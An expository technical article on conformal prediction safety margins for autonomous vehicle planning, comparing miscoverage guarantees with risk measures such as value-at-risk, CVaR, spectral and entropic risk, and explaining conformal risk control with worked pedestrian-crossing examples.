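# Risk measures beyond miscoverage in conformal safety guarantees for autonomous planning

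## What does a conformal safety guarantee promise a planner?

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to build regions that contain the true value with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed it for machine learning in general, and roboticists now use it to decide how much room an autonomous vehicle or aircraft should leave around obstacles. Its guarantee holds with a finite amount of data and requires no assumption about the predictor's accuracy or the shape of its error distribution. In its usual form, the guarantee limits miscoverage, the probability that the true value falls outside the predicted region. Researchers have since extended the method to limit other quantities, such as the expected loss or the average of the worst losses.

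Suppose a car is approaching a crossing with pedestrians on it. A trajectory predictor, usually a neural network, takes the pedestrians' positions over the last few seconds and outputs where each of them will probably be over the next few. A planner then chooses the steering and acceleration to bring the car to its goal without hitting anyone. Because the predictions will be somewhat wrong, engineers have the planner keep the car outside a disc around each predicted position. The radius of that disc is the safety margin. The car can hit someone if the margin is too small, but too large a margin may leave it no way through and keep it stopped at the crossing, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

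### Setting the margin

The version of the method that most people use is split conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe. The engineer trains the predictor on one part of the data and holds back the rest, $n$ cases that play no role in training. This held-out part is the calibration set. For each case in it, the engineer runs the predictor, compares the output with what actually happened and records a score, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For a pedestrian the obvious score is the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position. The engineer then picks a tolerable miscoverage $\eta$, sorts the scores and takes as the margin $q$ the $k$-th smallest, where

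$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\eta) \rceil .$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is that the score of a new case is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\eta$.

Suppose there are 99 recorded pedestrians, one error for each, and $\eta = 0.05$. Then $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the margin is the 95th smallest error, and four of the recorded errors are larger. If the margin is 0.8 metres, the planner stays at least 0.8 metres from the next pedestrian's predicted position.

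The rule works because, if nothing sets the new pedestrian apart from the 99 old ones, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are ranked together (leaving ties aside). It is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error exactly when it ranks among the lowest 95, which has a probability of 95 in 100. The formula includes the "+1" because the new case takes a place in the ranking too. Angelopoulos and Bates also give an upper bound on coverage of $1-\eta+1/(n+1)$ when the scores have a continuous distribution, so the rule doesn't overshoot its target by much.

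The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. Successive moments of one pedestrian's walk do not, since each position depends on the one before, so a calibration case is normally a whole recorded trajectory. The assumption also fails if the calibration data come from a simulator and the car drives in a real city, or if traffic changes over the day. The guarantee does not require an accurate predictor, but a poor one will have large errors and therefore a large, perhaps useless, margin.

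A finite margin also requires a minimum amount of data. If $k$ exceeds $n$, there is no such score and the only valid margin is infinite. The survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, gives the condition for a finite margin as $n \ge (1-\eta)/\eta$, which means at least 19 cases for 5% miscoverage.

### From coverage to collision avoidance

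A region that contains the pedestrian is not yet a safe drive. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, supplied the missing step for model predictive control (MPC), which means planning by repeatedly optimising a short future trajectory and carrying out its first step. Their controller predicts the pedestrians' positions, then searches for the cheapest trajectory whose distance from each predicted position is at least $\epsilon + q$, where $\epsilon$ is the clearance the designer wants and $q$ is the conformal margin for that moment. Write $x$ for the car's position, $Y$ for the pedestrian's true position and $\hat Y$ for the predicted one. Whenever the prediction error is at most $q$, the triangle inequality gives

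$$\|x-Y\| \;\ge\; \|x-\hat Y\| - \|Y-\hat Y\| \;\ge\; (\epsilon+q)-q \;=\; \epsilon .$$

If the pedestrian stays inside the disc and the car stays out of it, they can't collide. So if the car stays out, the probability of safety is at least the probability that the disc covers the pedestrian. The same proof applies to any constraint whose value changes at a limited rate as the obstacle moves, with the margin multiplied by that limit.

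A car that replans at every step drives only the first step of each plan, so the proof for the running controller requires only the one-step-ahead discs to hold at each step of the journey. Discs for later moments shape the plan, but the proof doesn't depend on them. This helps because errors several seconds ahead are much larger. In a test with three simulated pedestrians, the controller that replanned had an average cost of 367.1, compared with 414 for one that planned only once.

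Besides exchangeable data, the theorem requires that the pedestrians' behaviour not depend on what the car does and that the optimisation have a solution at every step. Lindemann and colleagues argue that the pedestrian condition holds approximately for a car that drives conservatively. That is still a strange assumption at a crossing, where people routinely stop, hurry or wave the driver on depending on what the car seems to be doing. The theorem also provides no fallback if the optimiser finds no plan.

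### The price of a whole horizon

So far the 5% applies to one prediction at one moment, but a planner must avoid collisions at every step of a drive. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss could reach 100% in the worst case. A simple remedy is to lower the chance of a miss at each step. The probability of at least one miss is no larger than the sum of the probabilities at each step (the union bound), so Lindemann and colleagues calibrate every step at 5%/20, or 0.25%, to keep the total to at most 5%.

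Dividing the 5% miss rate evenly among 20 steps raises the minimum calibration set from 19 trajectories to $0.9975/0.0025 = 399$, and with exactly 399 the margin at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. The bound is also usually loose. It allows for the case where no trajectory has misses at more than one step, but a predictor that misjudges a pedestrian's direction at one step will probably be wrong at the next one too. In the three-pedestrian test, with 2,000 calibration trajectories, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside their discs at all 20 steps. This is 99.6% coverage against a target of 95%, so the discs were larger than needed and left the car less room.

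Their harder test, a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, had limited calibration data: 1,500 trajectories for a drive of 60 steps. By the formula above, dividing the 5% by 60 would have made the largest recorded error the margin. Lindemann and colleagues divided by 30 instead. They also used the smallest margin found at any point in the drive for each look-ahead time, and let the optimiser violate the distance constraint, with a penalty, when it would otherwise have had no solution. The car broke the safety constraint in one run out of 100, and they took this as confirming the theorem. The result is good, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover the controller that produced it.

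A better remedy is to score each trajectory by its largest error over the whole horizon. A trajectory stays inside its discs at every step exactly when its score is below the margin, so the rank argument applies directly to the scores, and 19 trajectories are again enough for a finite margin at 5%. However, errors grow with look-ahead time, so the largest error nearly always comes from the last step, and the disc at the first step is far bigger than necessary.

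Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, solve this by multiplying the error at step $t$ by a weight $w_t$ before taking the maximum, which gives a disc of radius $q/w_t$ at that step. They optimise the weights to make $q$ as small as possible. The weights must come from a separate part of the calibration data, because choosing them on the same trajectories that set the margin would break exchangeability. On simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with 50 trajectories for the weights and 596 for the margin, average coverage over 100 random splits was 95.58% with weighting and 99.45% with the union bound, and the weighted regions were much smaller. On altitude predictions for a simulated F-16 fighter over 25 steps, the corresponding figures were 95.3% and 99.3%.

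Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the larger gain for pedestrians to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, since the union bound needs a quantile far out in that tail, where the errors are very large. Both approaches are still used. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which studies a robot that balances on a ball, calibrates each step separately and offers the union bound for the full horizon. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the weighted score.

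### What the promise leaves out

In the example with 99 errors and a margin of 0.8 metres, the four largest errors could be 0.9 metres each or 9 metres each, and the margin would be the same, because the rule uses only the 95th value and the order of the rest. A pedestrian who steps just outside the disc and one who runs straight into the car's lane both count as one miss. In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) similarly criticise probabilistic constraints in general for not accounting for rare, dangerous events beyond the chosen threshold.

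Many misses are harmless. A pedestrian who walks away from the car faster than predicted leaves the disc but endangers nobody. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) gives some sense of how common this is. There, the uncertainty is in the robot's own motion. The planner uses an approximate model, and the margin is based on the largest gap between the planned and actual paths on 100 calibration problems. With a simulated quadrotor and a coverage target of only 30%, about 80% of the plans reached the goal without a collision. Actual coverage was also above the target, so these two figures overstate the difference between coverage and safety. But plans with no margin still succeeded about 55% of the time, even though the simulation's random disturbances make it nearly impossible to follow a planned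 path exactly. Coverage is sufficient for safety but often far from necessary, and unnecessary coverage has a drawback, since the planner solved fewer problems as the margin grew.

The 95% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and new cases, not for each scene. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the regions always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. For a car, the small group might be pedestrians at night. No method can deliver the stated coverage for every input without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they can name in advance, as *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) recommends for driving scenarios,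 but each group then needs enough data of its own.

Choosing among plans can invalidate the average guarantee. If the predicted quantity depends on the plan, a planner that picks the best-looking of hundreds of candidates will tend to pick one whose prediction was too optimistic. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all the candidates, so it needs a separate exchangeability assumption for the chosen plan. Natraj and colleagues avoid the problem in principle by scoring each calibration problem on its worst feasible plan, though in practice they approximate this with ten plans per problem. Lindemann and colleagues avoid it only because the pedestrians in their setting do not react to the car.

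The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. With 99 cases and a 5% target, the margin's true coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across calibration sets, and roughly one set in 40 gives a margin that covers less than 90% of new cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which at a 90% target typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. A stricter alternative is a high-probability guarantee, which holds for all but a small stated share $\beta$ of calibration sets. The simplest way to get one in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues is to raise the quantile level from $1-\eta$ to $1-\eta+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$. With $\eta$ and $\beta$ both at 5%, this method needs about 640 cases to give a finite margin, although sharper corrections need fewer.

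More data will narrow that spread, but no amount of it will make the guarantee sensitive to the size of a miss. For that the score sheet has to change. Define a loss that equals 1 when the truth falls outside the region and 0 when it falls inside. The expected value of this loss is the probability of a miss, so

$$\text{miscoverage} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{truth outside the region}\}\big] \le \eta .$$

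Conformal prediction limits an expected loss, where the loss can take only two values. A designer can choose a different loss, and an obvious one would be the number of metres by which clearance falls short.

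## What can be limited instead of miscoverage?

To score a run in metres instead of as a hit or a miss, the designer has to choose a loss and a risk measure, which discussions of safe planning often conflate. The loss is a number for how bad a single run was, and the risk measure turns the distribution of losses over many runs into one number.

Suppose a designer wants at least 1 metre of clearance and tests two systems in 100 runs each. Both keep the full metre in 95 runs. In the other five, system A falls short by 0.1 m, so it passes the pedestrian at 0.9 m. System B falls short by 2 m, so its clearance is −1 m, which is a collision. If the pedestrian left the predicted region only in those five runs, miscoverage is 5% for both systems.

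### Choosing the loss

The simplest loss that separates the two systems is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0 for A and 5% for B. This loss is crude, since a bump at walking pace counts as much as a crash at 60 km/h, and passing someone with a centimetre to spare has a loss of 0. A graded loss can instead measure the missing clearance in metres, the speed at impact, or the injury that a crash model would predict from that speed. For planning around moving obstacles, *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2022) uses the distance from the vehicle to the nearest safe point, which is zero whenever the vehicle is safe.

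The example uses a loss $Z$ equal to the missing clearance where there is any and 0 otherwise, so that surplus clearance in good runs does not offset collisions in others. If surplus clearance counted as a negative loss, and system B had a metre to spare in each of its 95 good runs, its average loss would be −0.85 m despite the five collisions.

### Choosing the risk measure

The expected loss $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is the total shortfall divided by the number of runs, which is 0.005 m for A and 0.10 m for B. It distinguishes A from B, but not B from a third system that falls short by 0.1 m in every run and never touches anyone, because that system's expected loss is also 0.10 m. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) question whether a passenger would be happy with a car that doesn't crash on average. They find judging a system by its worst possible outcome no more practical,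 because a car that must never crash could never be driven.

Between those extremes, a designer can look at a quantile of the loss. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\beta$, where $\beta$ is now a number such as 0.9, is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \beta\},$$

the smallest loss that at least a share $\beta$ of runs do not exceed. At 90% it is 0 for both systems, because 95 runs in 100 have no loss. It is still 0 at 95%, and just above 95% it jumps to 0.1 m for A and 2 m for B. VaR is closely related to the guarantees in ordinary conformal prediction: the margin $q$ is an upper limit, set from data, on a quantile of the prediction error. Requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z) \le 0$ is the same as requiring no loss with probability at least $\beta$, which control engineers call a chance constraint.

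Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the quantiles from $\beta$ upwards:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 \mathrm{VaR}_v(Z)\,dv .$$

CVaR at the 90% level is the average shortfall over the worst ten runs in 100. For both A and B, five of those ten runs have a shortfall and five have none, so CVaR is 0.05 m for A and 1.0 m for B. CVaR is 0.1 m for the system that is always 0.1 m short, which distinguishes it from B even though the two have the same expected loss.

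CVaR is the average of the losses beyond VaR when the loss distribution is continuous, but that description can be wrong for a finite set of runs. In system B, the losses above the VaR of 0 average 2 m, while the losses at or above it include every run and average 0.10 m. Neither figure is the average of the worst tenth. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, gave the general definition, which counts only the part of the probability exactly at the VaR that belongs to the tail. In system B, that part is five of the 95 harmless runs.

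The same two mathematicians had already found a way to calculate CVaR without finding VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-t,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

For system B at 90%, $t=0$ gives $0.05 \times 2 / 0.1 = 1.0$ m and $t=1$ gives 1.5 m. The minimum is at $t=0$, the VaR. Any other $t$ gives a value at least as large as CVaR, so limiting the expression at one fixed $t$ also limits CVaR.

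CVaR gives every run in the tail the same weight, and all other runs none. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, generalised it to what are now called spectral risk measures, which weight the quantiles by a function $w$:

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 w(v)\,\mathrm{VaR}_v(Z)\,dv .$$

The weights are never negative, integrate to 1 and never decrease as $v$ rises, so a worse outcome never counts for less than a milder one. Constant weights give the expected loss. The Wang risk measure, which Eom and Ersal give as another example, uses $w(v)=\exp(\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}(v)-\gamma^2/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution. Its weights rise smoothly, with no cut-off below which runs are ignored. With $\gamma=1$, the five bad runs get 26% of the total weight, compared with 5% under constant weights,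 which gives 0.026 m for A and 0.52 m for B.

Entropic risk works on the losses rather than on their ranks:

$$\rho(Z) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma Z}\big].$$

The exponential gives large losses extra weight in the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into metres. With $\gamma = 1$ per metre, the entropic risk is 0.005 m for A and 0.28 m for B. With $\gamma = 5$ per metre, it is 0.006 m for A and 1.4 m for B. Entropic risk is close to the expected loss when $\gamma$ is very small and close to the worst case when $\gamma$ is very large.

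Optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs) replace the scaled $\max(\cdot,0)$ in the CVaR formula with a general function $\phi$. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, define them as

$$R(Z) = \inf_t \left\{ t + \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(Z-t)\big] \right\},$$

where $\phi$ is convex and never decreases, with $\phi(0)=0$ and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if it has a kink there, 1 among its possible slopes). One can think of $t$ as a sum set aside in advance and $\phi$ as the displeasure at a loss that differs from it. Taking $\phi(x)=x$ gives the expected loss, $\phi(x)=\max(x,0)/(1-\beta)$ gives CVaR, and $\phi(x)=(e^{\gamma x}-1)/\gamma$ gives entropic risk. The family overlaps with the spectral measures without containing them: the expected loss and CVaR belong to both, the Wang measure is only spectral, and entropic risk is only an OCE.

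### What makes a risk measure sensible?

A designer who can choose among many measures could pick the one that makes the system look best. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone add two more and argue that robots should use only measures with all six. To interpret the properties, they imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires the owner to deposit $\rho(Z)$ to cover the costs $Z$ that the robot may cause.

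- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$. A robot that costs less whatever happens never needs a larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z+c)=\rho(Z)+c$. A certain extra cost adds exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(aZ)=a\,\rho(Z)$ for $a\ge 0$. Changing from euros to cents changes nothing of substance.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$. Running two robots together needs no more than their separate deposits.
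- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up, because neither offsets the other.
- Law invariance: two robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

Only the spectral measures have all six properties, and each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The table gives each measure's value in the example, in metres, and the properties it lacks.

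| Risk measure | System A | System B | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.005 | 0.10 | none |
| VaR at 90% | 0 | 0 | subadditivity |
| CVaR at 90% | 0.05 | 1.0 | none |
| Wang, $\gamma=1$ | 0.026 | 0.52 | none |
| Entropic, $\gamma=1$ per metre | 0.005 | 0.28 | positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Worst case | 0.1 | 2 | none |

Coherent measures also give some protection against a wrong probability model, because each one equals the largest expected loss over some set of alternative distributions. For CVaR at 90%, that set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than ten times as likely as in the original. Raising the 5% chance of system B's collisions tenfold gives an expected loss of $0.5\times 2 = 1.0$ m, which is the CVaR. Dixit and colleagues build their planner on this property. They also use entropic value-at-risk, a coherent upper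 bound on CVaR whose set contains the distributions within a limited relative entropy of the original. For system B, entropic value-at-risk at 90% is about 1.8 m.

Majumdar and Pavone argue for the axioms by showing that breaking them leads to odd choices. Roboticists often use mean-variance, which is the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one controller has equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same four situations. The second costs more in the first situation and the same in the others, but its mean plus variance is 3.4375, compared with 3.75 for the first, so a robot using this rule would choose the second. Majumdar and Pavone credit mean-variance with law invariance only, but it satisfies translation invariance too. Yeh and colleagues count mean-variance among the OCEs, but by their own definition this holds only when no loss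 is too far below the average, and one is in this example.

Their example against VaR compares two options. The first has a cost of 1 or 2 with a probability of 40% each, and 3 with a probability of 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. VaR at 70% is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the second option despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion.

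### Where value-at-risk fails to add up

The ten-billion example shows that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its level. VaR also fails the subadditivity axiom, which matters when risks are combined. Suppose system B drives through two crossings, independently, with its 5% chance of a 2 m shortfall at each. VaR at 95% is 0 for each crossing, so an engineer who certified them separately and added the results would get 0. But the chance of getting through both without a shortfall is $0.95^2$, or 90.25%, which is below 95%, so VaR at 95% for the total shortfall is 2 m. CVaR at 95% is 2 m for each crossing and 2.1 m for the total, well below the 4 m sum. Lindemann and colleagues had to divide their 5% among the steps of a drive because small chances build up in the same way.

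Both faults arise because VaR puts all its weight on one quantile and none on worse outcomes. A spectral measure's weights never decrease as outcomes get worse. Acerbi's theorem includes this among its necessary and sufficient conditions for coherence, so a measure whose weights drop in the tail isn't subadditive in general.

*Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005), a defence of VaR in finance, shows that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for most assets, including ones with heavy tails. In its simulations, returns from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with a finite average produced almost no violations, but returns with rare large jumps did produce them. The exceptions it names are assets that hardly move most of the time and occasionally jump, such as a pegged currency before a devaluation. Collision losses fit that description rather well.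 Even so, subadditivity fails only over a range of levels. In the two-crossing example, VaR at 99% is 2 m for each crossing and 2 m for both together, which satisfies subadditivity. The failure of subadditivity is therefore a weaker argument against VaR in driving than its insensitivity to severity, which is present at every level.

### Do the axioms suit a robot?

Majumdar and Pavone's argument depends on measuring costs in money. Adding two repair bills makes sense, but adding two shortfalls in clearance is more doubtful. If the required clearance is one metre, passing two people at half a metre gives the same total shortfall as touching one person, and few would call those equally bad. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt subadditivity and comonotone additivity for low-level control. A humanoid robot may be penalised both for leaning and for looking away from its target, but it can't perform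 the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what diversifying between them would mean.

Replanning raises a different difficulty, because a plan can meet a risk limit in every situation the car may reach and still exceed it when assessed from the start. Suppose the designer requires the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes, a form of CVaR, to be at most 3. The car will soon be in one of two equally likely situations. One brings a certain loss of 3. The other brings a loss of 4 or 0 with equal probability, so its worst two-thirds also average 3. The plan is acceptable in either situation, but from the start the worst two-thirds of all outcomes average 3.375, and the planner must reject it. Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case and recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, counting the next step's risk as part of each step's loss. This removes the inconsistency, but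 they concede that the resulting number is hard to interpret. A plain CVaR over the whole drive has a meaning that one can explain to a regulator.

### Who decides how bad a crash is?

Unlike miscoverage, an average loss depends on a judgment about severity. A system that falls short by 1.2 m in 10 runs out of 100 has an expected loss of 0.12 m and a CVaR at 90% of 1.2 m, both worse than system B's 0.10 m and 1.0 m. But if we square the shortfalls because we think harm grows faster than distance, the expected loss becomes 0.144 against B's 0.20 and the CVaR becomes 1.44 against 2.0, so B is worse by both measures. Squaring never changes which of two systems has the higher VaR, because it preserves the order of the losses.

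The choice of weights is also subjective. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) reports that there had been very little guidance on how to choose them, and that weights derived from power utility functions, a respectable family, can give perverse results. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from how people judge risk in the same task.

Car makers can't avoid the question of severity in any case. The two main safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on the limits of systems that work as designed, treat risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control*, turn this into a formula by multiplying the two and adding up over all possible collisions:

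$$R_k = \int_{\text{collision}} s(z)\,p_k(z)\,dz .$$

Here $z$ stands for the positions and speeds of both vehicles at time $k$, $p_k$ for their predicted probability density, and $s$ for the severity of a collision. $R_k$ is thus an expected loss, with severity as the loss. The controller draws random samples of the other vehicle's position and speed, averages the severity over them (counting zero where there is no collision), and accepts only plans whose risk stays below a tolerance at every step.

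They compared this controller, which limits expected severity, with one that plans for the worst collision the prediction allows, in a simulation where another vehicle crosses the car's path. At the highest level of uncertainty, the worst-case controller stayed at least 20.3 m from the other vehicle, centre to centre, whatever the tolerance. The closest approach of the expected-severity controller shrank from 10.5 m to 3.5 m as the tolerance rose from 0 to 2,500, and it followed its path more closely. No run ended in a collision, but 3.5 m is only 0.5 m more than the distance at which the two outlines touch, and each of the 36 combinations of settings was run only once. The probabilities came from the prediction model itself, so the reliability of the limit on risk depends on that model's accuracy.

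They measure severity as the difference between the two vehicles' kinetic energies, $s=\tfrac12|m_1v_1^2-m_2v_2^2|$, because it is quick to compute. This formula gives a severity of zero to a head-on crash between identical cars at identical speeds. Because the error is in the loss itself, no risk measure applied afterwards could correct it.

Expected severity also doesn't distinguish frequent mild crashes from rare grave ones with the same average. For a 1,500 kg car, a limit of 1,000 joules allows either a 10% chance of hitting a stationary vehicle at 13 km/h or a 1% chance of hitting it at about 42 km/h. A designer who thinks the second is worse can make severity rise faster with speed or limit a tail average instead of the expectation.

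Tail averages are harder to estimate, however. With 100 runs, the estimate of CVaR at 90% depends on the worst ten, and the estimate at 99% on only the worst one. Suppose that one run in 1,000 ends in a crash with a severity of 200,000 joules. Such crashes add about 2,000 joules to CVaR at 90%, yet 100 test runs have a 90% chance of containing none. Tail averages are also harder to back-test, meaning to check against later losses. One can check VaR by counting the losses that exceeded it, but checking a tail average also requires their sizes. Daníelsson and colleagues gave this difficulty as a main reason banks had been slow to adopt tail averages. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, nevertheless replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

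If the loss has no upper limit, a crash too rare to appear in the data could be severe enough to push the average loss above any bound. The conformal methods of Yeh and colleagues and of Eom and Ersal therefore require the designer to state a maximum loss in advance.

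## How is expected loss kept below a limit with finite data?

Conformal risk control (CRC) limits the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the margin grows. Engineers can't yet observe the loss on the next drive, so CRC uses the maximum loss, $B$, in its place. It averages $B$ with the losses in the calibration set and widens the margin until that average is no higher than a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a generalisation of conformal prediction.

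### The rule

Calibration chooses a caution parameter $\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda$ means a wider margin. In ordinary conformal prediction each calibration case has a single score. In CRC it has a curve, $L_i(\lambda)$, which gives the loss in that case at every possible setting. If $\alpha$ is the limit on expected loss, CRC chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

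The expected loss of a new case at that setting, $\hat\lambda$, is then at most $\alpha$. The theorem assumes that the curves are exchangeable, never exceed $B$, never rise with $\lambda$ and meet a technical continuity condition. There must also be a most cautious setting, which for a car might mean staying parked, at which no case has a loss above $\alpha$. CRC uses this setting if no setting satisfies the rule.

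In the earlier example of 99 recorded pedestrians, the 95th smallest prediction error was 0.8 metres. Suppose the loss is the distance by which a pedestrian ends up outside a disc of radius $\lambda$ around the predicted position, capped at 2 m. For a prediction error $e$, the loss before the cap is $\max(e-\lambda,0)$, and the loss never rises as $\lambda$ increases. If a car stays at least $\epsilon+\lambda$ from the predicted position, then by the triangle inequality it falls short of the desired clearance $\epsilon$ by at most the loss before the cap.

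With $\alpha = 0.03$ m, the 99 losses can total at most $100\times0.03-2=1$ m. If the four largest errors are 0.9 m each, a margin of 0.8 m gives a total of only 0.4 m, so CRC chooses a smaller margin. If they are 9 m each, CRC widens the margin to 8.75 m, where each contributes a loss of 0.25 m. Ordinary conformal prediction at 5% gives 0.8 m in both cases. But the result depends heavily on the limit and the cap. With $\alpha=0.10$ m, the losses can total 8 m, and the cap limits the loss from each 9 m error to 2 m, so a margin of 0.8 m is again enough.

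### Why the rule works

The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with a setting that an engineer could choose only by knowing the new case in advance.

1. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses, including the new one, is at most $\alpha$.
2. The new loss is at most $B$, so any setting that satisfies the CRC rule also brings the average of all $n+1$ losses to $\alpha$ or below. It follows that $\hat\lambda\ge\lambda^*$. The same is true if CRC falls back on the most cautious setting.
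3. Losses never rise with $\lambda$, so the new case's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is at most its loss at $\lambda^*$.
4. The value of $\lambda^*$ depends on the collection of $n+1$ curves but not on their order. Under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is their average, which is at most $\alpha$.

Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the error exceeds the margin $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, so $B=1$ and the losses sum to the number of errors above the margin. With 99 cases and a limit of 0.05, that number plus 1 must be at most 5. At most four errors can therefore exceed the margin, and the smallest margin that meets this condition is the 95th smallest error.

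The rule doesn't push the expected loss far below the limit. For independent cases with non-negative losses, and with no setting at which many curves jump together, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least $\alpha-2B/(n+1)$. They tested the rule on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, partly because each had only 781 test images. The theorem permits this because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case.

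### The floor on sample size

Suppose $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$. With 999 calibration cases, the losses may total $1000\times0.01-1=9$, which could be nine of the worst possible outcomes or 90 losses of 0.1. With 99 cases they may total 0, so one scratch at a given setting rules that setting out. With 98 cases even a perfect record gives $1/99$, which is above the limit, and only the most cautious setting remains. In general the rule requires $B/(n+1)\le\alpha$, or

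$$n\;\ge\;\frac{B}{\alpha}-1 .$$

For miscoverage this is the same condition that made 19 the minimum at 5%.

The ratio $\alpha/B$ is the highest probability of the worst outcome that the limit allows if no other losses occur. A designer who gives a death a loss of 1 and sets the limit at one in a million per drive needs at least 999,999 recorded drives, even if none has a loss at the chosen setting. If one of the drives includes a death, the minimum rises to 1,999,999. Grading injuries more finely doesn't lower the loss-free minimum, which for a given limit depends only on the maximum loss, $B$. Near misses can add to the total loss, but a record without them doesn't reduce $B$.

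Designers can reduce $B$ by capping the loss, but then the guarantee no longer distinguishes among outcomes beyond the cap. In the pedestrian example, with a margin of 0.8 m, every error above 2.8 m counts the same. In the work that extends the rule to CVaR, Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by letting $B$ vary with $\lambda$. If the cautious setting also halves the car's speed, for instance, the maximum kinetic energy falls to a quarter, and so does the $B$ that the rule must add. This makes CRC practical for frequent, moderate losses such as intrusions into a clearance zone, but for deaths it needs about as much data as simply counting them.

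### When a wider margin raises the loss

The loss in the pedestrian example never rises with $\lambda$ because it depends only on the prediction error. As a measure of safety, though, it counts harmless misses, as miscoverage does, and its link to clearance holds only while the planner can stay outside the disc. Computing the loss from the drive itself avoids both problems, but that loss can rise with $\lambda$ because a wider margin can make a drive worse.

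A wider safety margin can increase the loss. Suppose a car with a margin of 0.5 m passes cleanly between a pedestrian and a cyclist. With 0.8 m, that gap is too narrow, so the car swings around both and comes 0.4 m too close to an oncoming van. With 1.5 m, it waits. The losses are therefore 0, 0.4 and 0 m. A wider margin can also make the car brake so hard that the driver behind hits it, or leave it without a route when it is already halfway across a junction. Recordings don't show what would have happened with another margin, so engineers usually have to replay each scene in a simulator to get the loss at every margin. They then also have to assume that the simulated losses are exchangeable with real ones.

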